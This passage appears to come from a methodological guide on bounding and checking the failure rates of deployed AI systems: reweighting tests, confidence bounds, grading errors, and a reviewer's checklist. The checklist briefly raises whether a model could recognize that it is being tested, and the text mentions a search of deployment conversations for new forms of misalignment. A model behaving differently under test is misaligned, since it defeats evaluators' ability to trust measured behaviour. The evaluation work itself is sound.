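Suppose the evaluator reported the 0.99% bound that allows for uncertain category shares. The table shows how likely samples of different sizes are to reveal that this bound is wrong.

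| Requests graded | Failures that contradict the bound | True rate 1.5 times the bound | Twice the bound | Three times the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 7 or more | 16% | 38% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 16 or more | 42% | 84% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 40 or more | 77% | over 99% | over 99% |

A useful rule is to grade enough requests to expect ten failures if the true rate equals the bound, as in the second row. For the 0.12% bound after a failure-free test set, that means about 8,300 requests. If the evaluator only needs to detect a true rate three times the bound, it is enough to expect four failures at the bound.

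A sample consistent with the bound is weak evidence for it, especially if the sample is small. It also covers only the weeks when it was collected. Williams and colleagues fixed their window in advance, from seven to 21 days after release. An evaluator who repeats a 5%-level test every month for a year has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm if the true rate is exactly at the bound. An anytime-valid test, such as one based on betting, can keep that chance at or below 5% across all the checks.

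#### Grading errors

Grading errors matter more when failures are rare. If a grader wrongly marks 0.5% of good responses as failures, a system with a true failure rate of 0.37% appears to fail 0.87% of the time. People should therefore review every response that an automatic grader flags. They should also review a random sample of the rest, since missed failures lower the measured rate.

Processing the deployment responses can bias their grades too. The GPT-5.5 system card reported an apparent rise in fabricated facts, but OpenAI believed its pipeline for removing personal details might be creating false positives. To limit this bias, the evaluator can process the test responses the same way and mix them with the deployment responses before grading.

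#### Finding the cause of a contradiction

When the check contradicts the bound, the evaluator can divide the gap by cause, roughly as OpenAI did. Suppose 17 of 1,000 deployment requests fail (1.7%), and a new log shows that agentic tasks have grown from 20% to 40% of use. Reweighting the original tests to the new mix raises the estimate from 0.37% to 0.53%, which explains only 0.16 points of the 1.33-point gap. The remaining 1.17 points must come from chance, from untested kinds of requests, or from a higher failure rate in use than in the tests. Reweighting would close little of that gap, so the next step is to read the 17 failures and look for what the tests lacked.

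The same sample can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to count. Williams and colleagues searched the GPT-5.4 conversations for new forms of misalignment and found none. They calculated that a search of 700,000 conversations would probably find any new type of misalignment with a rate of at least 0.003%, if the search detects every type that occurs ten times or more.

### The cost of direct measurement

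The deployment sample also gives a direct estimate of the failure rate, without weights or the assumptions of overlap and covariate shift. If the failure rate is 0.37%, a sample of 1,000 requests would contain about four failures. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound for four failures is 0.91%, slightly lower than the 0.99% from 10,000 weighted tests. But about three in ten such samples would contain five or more failures, which would give a bound above 1%.

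For the central estimate, the 10,000 tests are as precise as 3,760 graded deployment requests. About 14 failures among that many requests would give a bound of 0.58%. The effective sample size of 6,470 is a more cautious threshold. If that many deployment requests are available for grading, there is little reason to rely on a reweighted test set for the current rate.

Reweighting is still useful before release, when there are no deployment requests to grade. After release, it can estimate the failure rate under a different mix of requests, such as after a launch in a new market. Real requests may also cost more to grade, because of privacy rules or because a reviewer needs the user's files to judge the answer. In that case the evaluator can grade real requests only from the category that contributes most to the bound, which is agentic tasks in the example.

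### Updating the weights as traffic changes

When the mix of requests changes but the system and its tools stay the same, the evaluator sorts a new random sample of requests into the same categories and recomputes the bound. If agentic tasks grew to 30% of 5,000 new requests and the other categories shrank in proportion, the bound would rise from 0.99% to about 1.20%.

The separate bounds on the four failure rates hold for every mix at once, so each update adds error probability only from the new shares. An evaluator who plans 12 monthly updates can divide the one percentage point of error probability reserved for the shares among those updates. With the original mix, this raises the overall bound only from 0.99% to 1.00%.

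The evaluator should update the weights on a fixed schedule and whenever a category's share exceeds the largest value the bound allowed, which was 21.6% for agentic tasks. The evaluator should also separately count requests that fit no category, because a new use of the system would appear among them. After a new system prompt, tool or model version, the evaluator also needs new tests or a new graded sample from deployment.

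### What a reviewer should ask to see

Two of the items below concern covariate shift and overlap. Morrison and colleagues assume both in their estimates, and also assume that the model was not fitted to the data used to assess it. For a language model, the last assumption requires checking whether the test prompts were in the training data, since the model may then do better on them than on similar requests from users.

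| Ask for | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|
| The definition of a failure, and whether the rate is for the model alone or for the system with its filters | The tests and the deployment check measure different things |
| The dates, users and exclusions of the deployment log | The log leaves out a large group, such as business customers |
| The number of tests, failures and logged requests in each category | The report gives only percentages |
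| The share of deployment with no tests, and its upper bound | A share of zero from a sorter that had no "other" category |
| The largest weight, and the weight of every failure | One or two failures supply most of the estimate |
| The features, and evidence that failure rates agree within each category | The evaluator chose the features after seeing the failures |
| The tools, system prompt and files in the tests, and whether the model could recognize a test | The deployed system has tools that the tests lacked |
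| The formula, the confidence level and when the evaluator chose them | The reported figure is the lowest of several bounds |
| The allowance for error in the weights | The bound treats estimated weights as exact |
| The number of earlier versions that failed the same test | The report mentions only the final attempt |
| The raw test-set rate, the previous system's measured rate and estimates from other weights | The reweighted figure stands alone |
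| The plan for a check after release, with the sample size and the count that would contradict the bound | Nobody has said what result would show the bound to be wrong |

The counts by category are the most valuable item because a reviewer can use them to repeat most of the calculation. In the example, a reviewer needs only 12 numbers, the tests, failures and logged requests for each of four categories, to recompute the 0.37% estimate, the effective sample size and the 0.99% bound, and to see how each would change with a different mix of requests.
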